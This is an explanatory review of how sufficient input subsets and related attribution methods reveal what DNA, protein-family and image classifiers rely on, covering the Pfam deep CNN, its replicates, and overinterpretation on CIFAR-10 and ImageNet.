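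The fourth task is the most relevant to proteins. The researchers trained a recurrent network on about 180,000 designed protein pairs and a set of random pairings to predict whether two designed proteins would bind. They tested explanations for 478 designed pairs against two outside standards. One was the set of positions where the designers had placed hydrogen bonds to make each protein bind only to its partner. The other was a physics-based estimate, for each position, of how much the binding would weaken if the amino acid there were replaced with alanine, a small amino acid.

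On this task, Linder and colleagues also ran SIS with random amino acids in the hidden positions, averaging the prediction over up to 32 draws. The Scrambler did better than SIS with 32 draws, both at preserving predictions and when judged against the hydrogen bonds and energy estimates. This is the strongest evidence against SIS in the comparison, because neither method had access to the bonds or the estimates.

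SIS with a mean mask explained this network poorly. Mean and random masking of single words gave closely matching results in the beer reviews, but that evidently does not carry over to every network or to inputs with most positions hidden. This is a reason for caution about using fixed masks on proteins, though a network trained on pairs of very similar designed proteins may be unusually sensitive to such masks.

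The Scrambler needed about 70 times fewer runs of the network than SIS for explanations of comparable quality, when its training runs are averaged over all the sequences explained. If those were the 478 test pairs, training took roughly as many runs as using SIS on seven of them, so SIS would need fewer runs for anyone with only a few sequences to explain.

### Do masks fitted to one example pick up spurious signals?

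Linder and colleagues argue that a method that treats each input separately can overfit, choosing features that change the network's output for reasons specific to that input. A Scrambler has to find rules that work across thousands of sequences, which should exclude such features. Linder, La Fleur and colleagues made this argument in *Efficient inference of nonlinear feature attributions with Scrambling Neural Networks* (2020), before they tested SIS.

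The Scrambler paper's most direct evidence comes from RNA sequences with one inserted start codon and two stop codons. It compares two ways of scoring each sequence: optimising a separate mask from random starting scores, and refining the scores from a trained Scrambler. The refined scores were more reliable. In one example, the mask optimised from scratch got stuck in a poor solution.

This evidence is inconclusive for SIS because the separate masks came from gradient descent on continuous scores, which can get stuck in ways that depend on the starting point. SIS uses backward selection, which has no random starting point and tries every remaining feature at each step, although it can go wrong in other ways. SIS's poorer results on the protein pairs fit the claim, but they could also come from the choice of threshold or noise in 32 random draws.

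Other results suggest that masks for single examples can work well and that trained Scramblers also make errors. *Deciphering the impact of genetic variation on human polyadenylation using APARENT2* (2022) adapted the Scrambler approach to explain how a mutation changes a prediction. It reported that separate masks "worked stably" and did not train a Scrambler. In the 2022 comparison, a Scrambler marked ATGA as important in one sequence where only ATG mattered, because its training pushed it to keep a set amount of information. Refining the scores for that one sequence removed the extra letter. An occlusion Scrambler for APARENT, despite being trained on many sequences, exploited scattered Ts instead of disrupting known motifs until the researchers forced it to choose neighbouring letters.

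Whether a spurious signal should be filtered out depends on the purpose of the explanation. A biologist looking for general rules of binding will want to ignore the network's quirks, but someone checking whether the network is sound needs to see them because they affect its predictions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Masks*, a talk about the method, Linder, La Fleur and colleagues acknowledge that learning overall patterns "may not be desirable in some cases", though it could help uncover the rules of gene regulation. For auditing a classifier, searching each input separately has an advantage that these benchmarks do not measure.

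### Stability across similar models

Explanations can also differ because the networks differ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning*, tested how much attribution scores change between networks that perform almost equally well. They trained networks under three settings to predict how strongly certain fruit-fly transcription factors bind to 14-base sequences. The networks explained 98.0 to 98.5 per cent of the variation in binding.

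The researchers measured how well scores correlated across networks for 105 strongly bound sequences containing the motif TGATTTAT. In-silico mutagenesis gave more consistent scores than SHAP or gradient times input. When they examined individual motifs, DeepLIFT and two gradient-based methods occasionally gave negative scores to parts of TGATTTAT, while mutagenesis highlighted the whole motif each time.

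Wang and colleagues did not test SIS, so their study is only indirect evidence about it. Like mutagenesis, SIS uses the outputs for altered sequences rather than gradients. Gradients can be unreliable for one-hot inputs because the network never receives values between 0 and 1. But SIS also has a threshold and makes a long series of choices, and a small difference between networks could lead the search to make different choices.

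Scores that agree across networks can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained with different settings may have learned different things, in which case their explanations ought to differ. They also chose sequences short enough that each probably contains only one binding site. They warn that in longer DNA with several sites, other sites may compensate for a mutation in one. Mutagenesis could then give nearly identical scores for every network and still miss the sites, just as it misses the two upstream start codons.

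## Do protein family classifiers rely on biologically meaningful positions?

For DNA, researchers used the JASPAR motifs as an outside standard for judging subsets. For protein families, they can use alignments, which show the positions evolution has conserved, and folded structures, which show where those positions lie in space. The Google team used both to examine a deep convolutional network and found evidence that it classifies proteins for biologically relevant reasons. The subsets fit what biologists know about the families, but the team reported no comparison with random positions or with equally conserved ones, so the fit is weaker evidence than it first appears.

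### The networks and their data

The data and network designs came from *Using Deep Learning to Annotate the Protein Universe* (2019), by Bileschi, Belanger and colleagues, largely the same team. They took the seed sequences of Pfam 32.0 and randomly split every family with at least 10 members, with about 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for tuning and 10 per cent for testing. The 4,858 smaller families went entirely into the training set. This gave 1,086,741 training sequences from 17,929 families, and 126,171 sequences each for tuning and testing.

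The team compared three designs. The deep convolutional network (CNN) passes the sequence through many layers of dilated filters, which skip positions at regular intervals. The stretch of sequence that can influence one value therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the network can combine letters that are far apart. The shallow CNN has only one block of such layers. The third design, a bidirectional LSTM, is a recurrent network that reads the sequence once from each end, updating its memory at each position.

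All three models compute a list of features for each position, then combine these lists into one for the whole sequence. The two CNNs keep each feature's highest value across the sequence, while the recurrent network takes the average. A final layer converts the combined list into 17,929 probabilities. Taking the maximum may help explain why a few positions can be enough for a CNN, since hiding a position has no effect unless it changes the highest value of some feature.

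Bileschi and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.495 per cent for the deep CNN on the test set and 1.8 per cent for the recurrent network. For the protein study, the team trained each design ten times from different random starts, giving 30 networks. The three cases below all concern the deep CNN. The preprint's findings also appear in the abstract of the journal version, *Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets*.

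### Four billion runs

Searching every seed sequence would have taken too long, so the team drew a random 1 per cent and left out sequences of more than 500 amino acids, about 2 per cent of the total. This left 13,188 sequences from 5,933 families, with an average length of about 144. One backward sweep over a sequence of that length takes 10,440 runs of the network, so sweeping all 13,188 sequences with each of 30 networks takes about 4.1 billion runs.

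This is a lower bound, because a sequence with a second sufficient subset needs a second sweep, and because the number of runs grows faster than sequence length. For example, two sequences of 144 positions take 20,880 runs in total, but two sequences of 44 and 244 positions, which have the same average length, take 30,880. A sequence of 500 positions takes 125,250 runs, twelve times as many as one of average length.

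Bileschi and colleagues measured the deep CNN at 9.7 sequences a second on one processor core. At that rate, the sweep for an average sequence would take about 18 minutes, and the sweeps for the ten deep CNNs alone would take about four and a half years. The searches for different sequences are independent, so the team spread them over many ordinary processors. They ran the whole experiment many times while refining their methods.

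The sample must have come from the whole seed set, because its size matches 1 per cent of that set (about 13,400 sequences), whereas 1 per cent of the test set would be only about 1,260. Roughly four in five of the sampled sequences would therefore have been in the training data, so the subsets mostly explain decisions about proteins that the networks had already seen with their correct labels.

### Haemoglobin in the folded protein

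Human haemoglobin contains two kinds of chain, α and β. In each, the 10 to 15 per cent of positions that were enough for the deep CNN to classify the chain look scattered in the written sequence. The team therefore marked them on a solved three-dimensional structure of haemoglobin from the Protein Data Bank. This display, called SIS-3D, shows the chain's backbone in grey and the subset's amino acids as blue spheres.

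In the folded protein, the blue spheres cluster around the haem, a flat molecule with an iron atom at its centre that binds oxygen. Each chain holds its haem in a pocket that is highly characteristic of globins. The network had never received a structure, and the team concluded that it had learned "non-trivial information about the globin domain".

The display makes some shortcuts less likely. For example, a network that recognised globins by a short run of letters at one end of the sequence would probably not have produced this pattern. However, the team judged the clustering by eye and did not report how much to expect by chance. A globin is small and folds around its haem, so even a random selection of positions would include some near the haem pocket.

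Conservation is a harder problem, because a network that simply relied on conserved positions would produce much the same picture. *Bioinformatic Characterization and Molecular Evolution of the Lucina pectinata Hemoglobins*, a study of clam haemoglobins, describes earlier work by Ptitsyn and Ting that compared 12 globin subfamilies and found two clusters of conserved positions. One cluster has 13 positions that touch the haem or lie close to it, and the other has six that lie far from the haem and may help the protein begin to fold. About two-thirds of these conserved positions are therefore near the haem.

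Suppose a globin domain has 110 positions, 30 of them near the haem, and a subset contains 12 positions, 8 of them near the haem. The table compares this made-up result with two kinds of random selection to show how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Where the 12 positions come from | Expected number near the haem | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 110 positions | 3.3 | 0.3 per cent |
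| The 19 conserved positions | 8.2 | 76 per cent |

The same subset would be strong evidence that the positions were not chosen at random, but no evidence that the network relies more on the haem pocket than on other conserved parts of the protein. The comparison with other conserved parts also depends on which positions count as conserved. *A phylogenomic profile of globins* aligns sequences using 37 conserved positions, mostly buried in the protein and spread over seven of its eight helices and the links between them. Of these positions, only F8 must have the same amino acid, histidine, in every sequence.

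Relying on conserved positions would be a sensible way to recognise a globin, and may be all a biologist needs for family assignment. But it would not show that the network has learned anything specific to oxygen transport. The β chain adds little independent support, because the α and β chains descend from a common ancestor and fold in nearly the same way.

### The Kunitz family and the SIS logo

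A subset from one protein may reflect that protein's peculiarities, so the team also combined subsets from many members of one family, the Kunitz domain. This short domain occurs in many proteins that block protein-cutting enzymes. From Pfam's full collection, which is much larger than the seed set, the team took many sequences that the deep CNN assigned to this family with a probability of at least 0.9.

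They found the SIS collection for each sequence, replaced every amino acid outside the subset with X, and placed the masked sequences in the family's alignment. Then they counted how often each amino acid occurred in each column. A made-up family of four sequences illustrates the method.

| Aligned sequence | With only the subset visible |
|---|---|
| CGKCAW | CXXCXX |
| CGRCSW | CXXCXX |
| CAKCAW | CXXXXW |
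| CGKCTW | CXXCXX |

All four sequences have cysteine (C) in columns 1 and 4 and tryptophan (W) in column 6, so these three columns are equally conserved. The cysteine in column 1 appears in four subsets, the cysteine in column 4 in three, and the tryptophan in only one. Three of the sequences have glycine (G) in column 2, but no subset includes it.

The SIS logo displays these counts as stacks of letters, in the same style that biologists use for ordinary alignments. In an ordinary logo, the height of a column is its relative entropy,

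Σ_a p_a log₂(p_a / q_a),

where p_a is the frequency of amino acid a in the column and q_a is its usual frequency in proteins. The unit is the bit. A column that always contains leucine, a common amino acid, is about 3.3 bits high, while one that always contains the much rarer tryptophan is about 6.6 bits high. Rare amino acids therefore stand out even when they are no more conserved than common ones.

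For the Kunitz family, the prominent positions in the SIS logo largely matched the highly conserved columns of the alignment, but some conserved columns were missing. The team explains that the network learns to tell families apart, and a conserved position does little to identify the Kunitz family if it also occurs in a similar context in many other families.

Redundancy could have the same effect. In the made-up family, the first cysteine might be enough in combination with either the second cysteine or the tryptophan. A minimal subset then leaves out the third letter, even though the network responds to it. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the logo, but we could test them directly. If the output reaches 0.9 when the network is given only columns 1 and 6, the tryptophan is informative and was left out only because it wasn't needed. A gap in a SIS logo is therefore weak evidence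 that a network ignores a position.

The match with conserved columns is also less surprising given how Pfam assigns sequences to families. A sequence enters the Kunitz family in Pfam's full collection because it fits the family's profile HMM, in which conserved columns count most. A classifier that recognises thousands of varied members from a few letters each would almost have to use these columns, because they are what the members have in common, unless it relied on some side effect of how curators had prepared the sequences. The logo is useful evidence that the classifier does not rely on such a side effect for this family.

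As with haemoglobin, the team judged the agreement by eye, and one family out of 17,929 can't show how common such agreement is. A broader test could use the 13,188 sequences they had already sampled. These average only about two per family, too few for a logo, but Pfam has a seed alignment for every family. One could count how often the positions in a subset fall in conserved columns of the alignment and compare this with positions drawn at random from the same sequences.

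### An EF-hand in the wrong family

In the third case, the deep CNN misclassified an EF-hand, a pair of helices joined by a loop that often binds calcium. Pfam divides EF-hands among several families, and the network assigned a member of EF-hand_6 to EF-hand_1 with a probability of nearly 1. The sequence, Q22DM3_TETTS/41-68, covers 28 positions of a protein from a single-celled organism. The team chose it because the network gave the wrong family such a high probability and because it seldom confused these two families.

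To explain the error, they compared the sequence's subset with the subsets of other sequences from both families. They replaced all letters outside the subsets with X, then measured the edit distance between sequences, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another.

For example, XXDXDXG and XDXDXGX contain the same pattern, shifted by one place. They differ at six of seven positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first X and adding one at the end turns the first sequence into the second. Edit distance therefore tolerates small shifts, which is useful when related domains begin at slightly different points.

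The misclassified sequence's subset was 2 edits from the nearest subset in EF-hand_1, the wrong family, and 3 edits from the nearest in EF-hand_6, the right one. It was also closer to the wrong family on average. In the team's view, this explains the mistake numerically, whereas the original paper on sufficient input subsets described misclassifications only in words.

A margin of one edit is very small, and the edit may not involve an amino acid. The Xs count as letters, so two identical patterns in domains of 28 and 29 positions are one edit apart. The nearest distance also tends to be smaller for a larger family, because it offers more chances of a close match. The average distance avoids this effect of family size, but it is still affected by the Xs.

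The comparison is also partly circular. The subsets from the misclassified sequence and from correctly classified EF-hand_1 sequences all make the network predict EF-hand_1, and patterns that lead one network to the same answer will often resemble one another. The result would be stronger evidence if correctly classified EF-hand_6 sequences were consistently closer to their own family, by a clearly larger margin than this sequence was to the wrong one.

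The word "misclassified" needs caution here because both EF-hand families belong to the same Pfam clan. Pfam groups related families into clans, often because a single profile could not cover a large and varied family. Bileschi and colleagues note that the boundaries between families within a clan may be less meaningful, and that a sequence can belong to more than one of them. They also found 11 test sequences that all 13 networks in an ensemble gave the same wrong label, and whose correct labels seemed ambiguous. One was identical to sequences with the label that the networks had predicted, and Pfam was about to merge the two families. The EF-hand error may likewise be due as much to where curators drew the boundary between the families as to the network.

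### Evidence from single substitutions

Bileschi and colleagues looked for biological knowledge in the deep CNN without using sufficient subsets. They retrained it on Pfam's full collection with an extra first layer that describes each amino acid by five numbers, which the network learned from unaligned sequences. Amino acids with similar numbers tended to be those that replace one another in related proteins, according to BLOSUM62, a standard table compiled from alignments.

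They then tried all 3,648 possible single substitutions in a 192-position domain of a pig ATPase and measured how much each one changed the network's probabilities for all families. One region of the domain is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape. Most substitutions there had almost no effect, except those that introduced phenylalanine, tyrosine or tryptophan, which are known to promote order. In the two helices that cross the cell membrane, the network disfavoured proline and electrically charged amino acids, which agrees with existing knowledge.

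This evidence complements the subsets because each test sequence differs from a natural protein by one letter, so the network receives nearly normal input, whereas a sufficient subset leaves most of the sequence blank. The effects of particular amino acids are also harder to explain by conservation alone, although the network could have learned some of them from the letters that usually appear at those positions. But the main example is again a single protein, and a change in the predicted family is only a rough proxy for a change in the protein's function.

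### Close relatives in the training data

A random split puts close relatives in both the training and test data. *Evaluating large language models for annotating proteins* warns that a model can then classify a test sequence by memorising similar training sequences. Such a model might rely on letters that a few close relatives happen to share, rather than those the whole family needs to fold and work.

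Bileschi and colleagues therefore made a second, clustered split. They grouped the members of each family by similarity and did not divide any group between the training and test sets, so that each test sequence shared less than 25 per cent of its amino acids with any training sequence from its family. They trained new networks on this split. In 2026, *ET-Pfam* reported results on a version of the split that excluded duplicates and proteins of 1,024 amino acids or more. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

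| Method | Random split | Clustered split, Bileschi and colleagues | Clustered split, *ET-Pfam* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deep CNN | 0.495 | 27.7 | 34.21 |
| Ensemble of deep CNNs | 0.159 | 12.2 | 18.05 |
| Profile HMMs | 1.414 | 18.1 | 29.28 |
| *ET-Pfam* ensemble | – | – | 7.00 |

A single deep CNN made fewer errors than profile HMMs on the random split but more on distant relatives. The profile HMMs had an advantage in the first two columns because Bileschi and colleagues kept Pfam's original alignments, which included the test sequences. *ET-Pfam* rebuilt the alignments without the test sequences, and the deep CNN still did worse than the profile HMMs. The most accurate method in the table starts from a protein language model, a network that has learned general patterns from a vast number of unlabelled sequences.

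The networks in the protein study trained on the random split, so their low error rates are weak evidence that they learned what distant family members share. Such networks do more than memorise, however. Bileschi and colleagues trained a deep CNN without 5,568 small families, then used its internal features to compare test sequences with known members of those families. This method misclassified 14.9 per cent of 710 test sequences from the small families when given one known member per family, and 9.0 per cent when given two. Features that work for families absent from training must be fairly general, though some of these test sequences may have been close relatives of the known members.

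If sufficient subsets showed that a network trained on the clustered split relied on the same conserved columns in distant relatives as in close ones, that would be better evidence that it uses biologically meaningful positions than either the haemoglobin picture or the Kunitz logo. The protein study did not make this comparison.

The search cannot reveal whether a classifier uses sequence length as a shortcut. *ET-Pfam* warns that input length may become the main feature for models built to classify one pre-cut domain at a time. Masking replaces letters with X without removing any positions, so every sufficient subset keeps the original length and the original distances between the visible letters. Length alone is evidently not enough for a decision, since a sequence of only Xs favoured no family. But it could make a few visible letters sufficient when they otherwise would not be, and it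 would never appear in a subset because the search cannot mask it. Adding or removing some of the Xs at either end, and checking whether the probability stays above 0.9, would show how much length matters.

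## Do different networks rely on the same parts of a sequence?

The haemoglobin, Kunitz and EF-hand results all come from the deep CNN. The Google team also ran the search on the shallow CNN and the LSTM, using all ten trained copies (replicates) of each design. The three designs differed in how many positions they needed and where in the sequence those positions lay. Even among replicates of the deep CNN, one replicate often failed to reach the same decision when given another's subset.

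### Clustering subsets and exchanging them

Carter and colleagues introduced two tools for comparing networks. In one, they collected the subsets from many inputs that led to the same decision and grouped similar subsets using DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that needs only a distance between each pair of items. DBSCAN starts a cluster where enough items lie close together, extends it through their neighbours, and leaves out isolated items.

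The distance depends on the kind of data. For DNA, Carter and colleagues used edit distance. For reviews, they used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of words that two subsets have in common. "Complex aroma" and "aroma complex interesting cherries" share two of four words, so their distance is 0.5. For handwritten digits they used the energy distance,

D = 2E‖X_1 − X_2‖ − E‖X_1 − X_1′‖ − E‖X_2 − X_2′‖,

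where X_1 and X_1′ are random pixel positions from one subset, and X_2 and X_2′ are random positions from the other. Take two subsets in a single row of pixels, one at columns 0 and 2 and the other at columns 1 and 3. They share no pixels, but D is only 1. If the second subset moves to columns 10 and 12, D rises to 18. Similar strokes in slightly different places therefore end up in the same cluster.

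For one transcription factor, the DNA subsets formed two clusters of short sequences, and each cluster matched a different aspect of the factor's known motif. So a single network can rely on more than one typical pattern for the same decision.

To compare two networks, Carter and colleagues clustered their sufficient input subsets together and counted how many in each cluster came from each network. For the digit 4, most clusters contained subsets from only one network. The CNN's subsets were connected strokes, while the multilayer perceptron's were scattered pixels. The CNN had a test accuracy of 99.1 per cent and the perceptron 98.3 per cent. The result was less clear-cut for the beer reviews. The table shows six of the 13 clusters for a positive aroma rating.

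| Most common subset in the cluster | Times it occurred | Share of the cluster from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| great | 248 | 21% |
| delicious | 56 | 0% |
| pumpkin pie | 25 | 24% |
| very nice | 23 | 0% |
| best smelling | 23 | 47% |
| complex aroma | 5 | 70% |

The contrast between "delicious" for the CNN and "complex aroma" for the LSTM is real, but the "complex aroma" cluster is tiny. The LSTM also supplied 21 per cent of the "great" cluster, which includes "amazing", "wonderful" and "fantastic". These four subsets alone occurred 554 times, so at least 116 of the cluster's subsets came from the LSTM. It therefore used general praise too, though perhaps in combination with other words. DBSCAN also leaves out unusual combinations, which a network with more varied subsets will produce more often. The clusters are therefore a better guide to what kinds of evidence each network uses than to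 how often it uses them.

The other tool tests one network on the subsets found for another. If S is sufficient for network A, one masks everything outside S and checks whether network B's output also reaches the threshold. This requires no measure of similarity between subsets. For digits and beer reviews, subsets found for one network typically failed this test on another.

### How much of a protein each network needs

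For the proteins, the Google team divided the number of positions in each subset by the length of the sequence. They did this for the whole 1 per cent sample and all 30 networks, with a threshold of 0.9. The table shows the results alongside how each design combines its positions.

| Network | Method of combining positions | Share of the sequence needed | Preference for the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
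| LSTM | Average | Smallest | Strongest |
| Shallow CNN | Maximum | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Deep CNN | Maximum | Largest | Weakest |

A network that needs less of the sequence isn't necessarily better. In the tests by Bileschi and colleagues, the LSTM made more than three times as many errors as the deep CNN. A network that needs little evidence may be useful for incomplete sequences, but it may also be more likely to accept an unrelated protein that happens to share a few letters with the family. The Google team therefore left the choice to the user, who has to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

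Subset size also depends on how confident a network's probabilities are. Suppose a network scores all 17,929 families equally when the sequence is blank, and each visible letter adds 1 to the correct family's score. The last layer makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, so the correct family's probability reaches 0.9 once 12 letters are visible. A second network that multiplies every score by 1.5 needs only 8 letters, although the two networks rank the families identically for every input. The LSTM's subsets could therefore be smaller because it extracts more information from each letter, or only because it is more confident. Setting a separate threshold for each network, so that all have the same error rate above it, would make the comparison fairer.

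### Why the ends of the domain?

The difference in location first appeared in the lactate dehydrogenase family. The team made a SIS logo of this family for each of the three designs, using sequences from Pfam's full collection. The logos shared many positions, but the LSTM's positions were almost all at the start and end of the domain, while the deep CNN often needed some from the central region too.

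To check whether this family was typical, the team converted every position in the sample's subsets to a fraction of the sequence length. All three designs favoured the ends, and the order was the same as for lactate dehydrogenase. The ten replicates of each design gave very similar distributions, so the pattern must come from something they share, such as the design, the training data or the search, rather than from the random start. The search is an unlikely cause, because a rule that breaks ties by position, like the one that affected the CIFAR-10 images, would favour only one end of the sequence.

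The team suggested that the pattern may arise because recurrent networks can have difficulty learning from distant parts of a sequence. During training, the error signal travels back through the network one position at a time and can fade as it goes. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, measured this fading in bidirectional LSTMs that classify text. Some of their networks used only the final state from each direction, while others pooled (combined) the states at all positions. Early in training, the signal in the unpooled networks had almost vanished by the middle of the text. In the pooled networks it was nearly the same everywhere, because each position had a direct route to the output.

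Maini and colleagues then trained networks on 10,000 film reviews, placing each review between unrelated Wikipedia sentences that made up two-thirds of the text. The unpooled LSTM classified 50 per cent of the test reviews correctly, no better than chance. Averaging the states raised accuracy to 84 per cent, and taking the maximum raised it to 86 per cent. When the researchers masked a few words at a time in ordinary text, the unpooled network responded mainly to words near the ends, while the pooled networks showed no such bias.

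The protein LSTM averages over all positions, like the other pooled networks, so fading signals are a weak explanation for its preference for the ends of the sequence. They also don't explain why the two CNNs, which are not recurrent, favour the ends too. However, text differs from protein sequences, and masking a few words is a milder test than masking most of a sequence.

Averaging the LSTM's states does not seem to favour the ends of a sequence. In a sequence of length L, the letter at position t can influence L − t + 1 states in the forward direction and t states in the backward direction. The total is L + 1 for every position, so averaging gives no position an obvious advantage if the network's memory lasts. If the memory fades after a few steps, letters in the middle should have the advantage, because they have neighbours on both sides. But the LSTM differs from the CNNs in both pooling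 and recurrence, and comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Training an LSTM with max pooling and a CNN with average pooling would separate them.

The team also suggested that the edges carry extra information because curators decided where to cut each domain. This explanation could apply to all three designs, since they trained on the same pre-cut sequences. If curators always start a domain five letters before a certain cysteine, that cysteine will be at position 6 in nearly every member of the family. Farther from the edges, insertions and deletions shift the letters, so position is a less reliable clue. An LSTM can easily use distance from the edge because it begins from the same state at each end of every sequence.

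Later papers confirm that these networks need pre-cut input. *ET-Pfam* notes that the ensemble of deep CNNs requires the start and end marks that curators assigned. *ProteInfer, deep neural networks for protein functional inference*, which describes networks for whole proteins, says that the earlier CNNs cannot label full-length sequences because they were trained on pre-cut domains and predict only one label. However, a network can need pre-cut input without using the position of the cuts to recognise the family.

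The amino acids near the ends may also matter biologically. Lactate dehydrogenase, for instance, has a glycine-rich loop near the start of this domain that helps hold the helper molecule NAD, so a network that relies on this part of the sequence may be using a functional site. One could test this by repeating the search with the domains cut differently, for example with ten more amino acids of the natural protein on each side. If the subsets still contained the same amino acids, the network would be recognising those amino acids themselves. If the subsets moved to the new ends, or the network no longer recognised the family, its original decision must have depended on where the domains were cut.

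### Retraining the same network

The replicates of each design had similar accuracy, and their subsets had similar locations on average. To test whether replicates also relied on the same parts of individual proteins, the team picked two of the ten deep CNNs at random and gave each network the subsets found for the other across the whole sample. The predictions often fell below the threshold, and the team concluded that the two networks classify sequences for different reasons. *Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets* reports in its abstract that behaviour varies "considerably" with parameter initialization as well as architecture.

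One randomly chosen sequence, F1QK57_DANRE/2132-2166, is a stretch of 35 amino acids from a zebrafish protein. The search found one subset of it for each network, and the two subsets barely overlapped. If each subset had contained 10 of the 35 positions, random selection would have given an overlap of about three positions on average.

Low overlap is weak evidence of different reasoning, because one network can have several sufficient subsets for the same input. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that preserved at least 90 per cent of an image classifier's original confidence. Their widest search found two or more such groups in about 18 per cent of the photographs when groups could not share any patches, and in about 31 per cent when they could share one.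 The paper also reports averages that are hard to reconcile with these percentages, so the exact frequencies are uncertain. But banning shared features, as a SIS collection does, clearly hides some alternatives.

This can make two similar networks look different, as in the following example. Networks A and B both give a high output when features 1 and 2 are visible or when features 2 and 3 are visible, and both output 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.9.

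| Visible features | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2, 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For network A, the search masks feature 3 first and returns {1, 2}. For network B, it masks feature 1 first and returns {2, 3}. The feature left over is not sufficient on its own in either case, so the search stops after one subset. The two subsets share only feature 2, but each is sufficient for both networks. Testing each network on the other's subset would reveal this agreement, but comparing the subsets' positions would not.

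The zebrafish case is slightly stronger than overlap alone suggests. The search found only one subset for each network, so the rest of the sequence was not enough for that network. If the two subsets had shared no positions, each would have lain entirely within the remainder that the other network had failed to classify, and would almost certainly have failed to transfer unless revealing fewer letters raised the output. The few letters they did share allow the kind of agreement in the example.

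Failed transfer is stronger evidence because it shows directly that the two networks respond differently to the same input, but it can still exaggerate the difference. FindSIS stops as soon as the output reaches 0.9, so a subset may be only just sufficient for the network it came from, and a slightly less confident replicate might give the same family a probability of 0.85. Judged by the threshold alone, this is as much a failure as a probability near zero, so the full distribution of predictions matters. As with the digits and beer reviews, the failure may also come from the two networks reacting differently to the mask.

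One way to reduce both problems is to search for a subset that satisfies both networks from the start. This requires only a new function,

f(x) = min(f_A(x), f_B(x)),

where f_A and f_B are the two networks' probabilities for the same family. If the resulting subsets are hardly larger than those for one network, the two have plenty of usable evidence in common. If they are nearly as large as the two separate subsets combined, the networks probably need different evidence, at least when the rest is masked.

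Errors on complete sequences provide evidence that doesn't depend on masking. Bileschi and colleagues found that replicates of the deep CNN make different errors, which is why combining them helps. A single network misclassified 625 test sequences and a majority vote of 13 misclassified 201, so the vote corrected at least 424 of the single network's errors. This confirms that retraining changes what the network learns, but those are only about 0.3 per cent of the test set. The replicates give the same label for nearly all natural domains, even if they rely on different parts of the sequence.

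### Predicting the effects of mutations

Agreement on natural domains may be all a biologist needs to assign families. But the network's preference for the ends of a sequence is a problem for predicting the effects of mutations because, as the Google team warned, the network may underestimate the damage from mutations in the middle.

A network may respond to the middle of a protein even when the subset lies at the ends, because the response can be too small to notice when the output is a probability. Suppose the correct family's score is 20 points above the combined score of all the others, and a mutation in the middle reduces this lead to 15. The probability of a wrong family rises from about 2 in a billion to 3 in 10 million, so the correct family's probability still rounds to 1. The drop would be clear in the scores before they are converted to probabilities, but using those scores doesn't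 help if the network has learned nothing about that part of the protein.

The predicted effect of a mutation may differ between replicates, because one network may rely on a letter that another does not. Bileschi and colleagues used a single deep CNN to map the effects of every substitution in the pig ATPase domain. The map's main patterns agreed with known biology, but some of the predicted effects of individual substitutions might change if the network were retrained. Repeating the map with several replicates would show which effects are stable, and averaging the results would reduce the influence of any one random start. Averaging would not remove the preference for the ends of the sequence, since all ten replicates of each design share it.

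## Does a small or meaningless-looking subset show that a classifier is unsound?

The protein networks needed only a small part of each sequence, and two copies of one network often needed different parts. Image classifiers behave similarly, and anyone can look at the pixels that remain in a photograph and judge whether they make sense. Carter and colleagues released a study of such classifiers in March 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They define overinterpretation as a confident decision based on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

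Overfitting lowers accuracy on test images, but overinterpretation may not, because the test images usually share the quirks of the training images. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer. Overinterpretation also differs from adversarial examples, in which someone alters the image to fool the network. The pixels in a sufficient subset keep their original values.

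### Five per cent of a photograph

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, ran backward selection on every image, and kept only the last 5 per cent of pixels, about 51 of 1,024, masking the rest. They then trained new networks only on these reduced images, and did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. Random guessing would give 10 per cent.

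| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| Full | 5% chosen by the search | 92.48 | 94.76 | 93.27 |
| Full | 5% at random | 9.98 | 10.08 | 10.02 |
| 5% chosen by the search | 5% chosen by the search | 92.49 | 94.96 | 92.60 |
| 5% at random | 5% at random | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when given only the chosen pixels, although they had never been trained on masked images. They were slightly more confident than on the full photographs. The sufficient subsets were even smaller, averaging 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the image at a threshold of 0.99.

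Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence. Their accuracy was 19.2 per cent when the images kept 5 per cent of their pixels, 40.0 per cent when they kept 30 per cent, and 68.2 per cent when they kept half. Human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is about 94 per cent.

This shows that people can't interpret the subsets, but not that the pixels are irrelevant. Fifty-one scattered pixels would be hard to recognise as a horse even if all of them lay on the horse. A network receives the exact colour and location of each pixel, which a person can't use nearly as well.

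The ImageNet results are more informative because readers can see what the pixels belong to. For the Inception v3 network, an average of 9.14 per cent of the image was enough for 90 per cent confidence. The average ranged from 1.1 per cent for bearskin hats to 40.0 per cent for English foxhounds. In one pizza photograph, the subset lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and the subsets for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky.

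Such a network might misclassify other round things on tables as pizza. But a sufficient subset of bamboo pixels doesn't show that the network ignores the panda, since the panda's pixels might form another sufficient subset.

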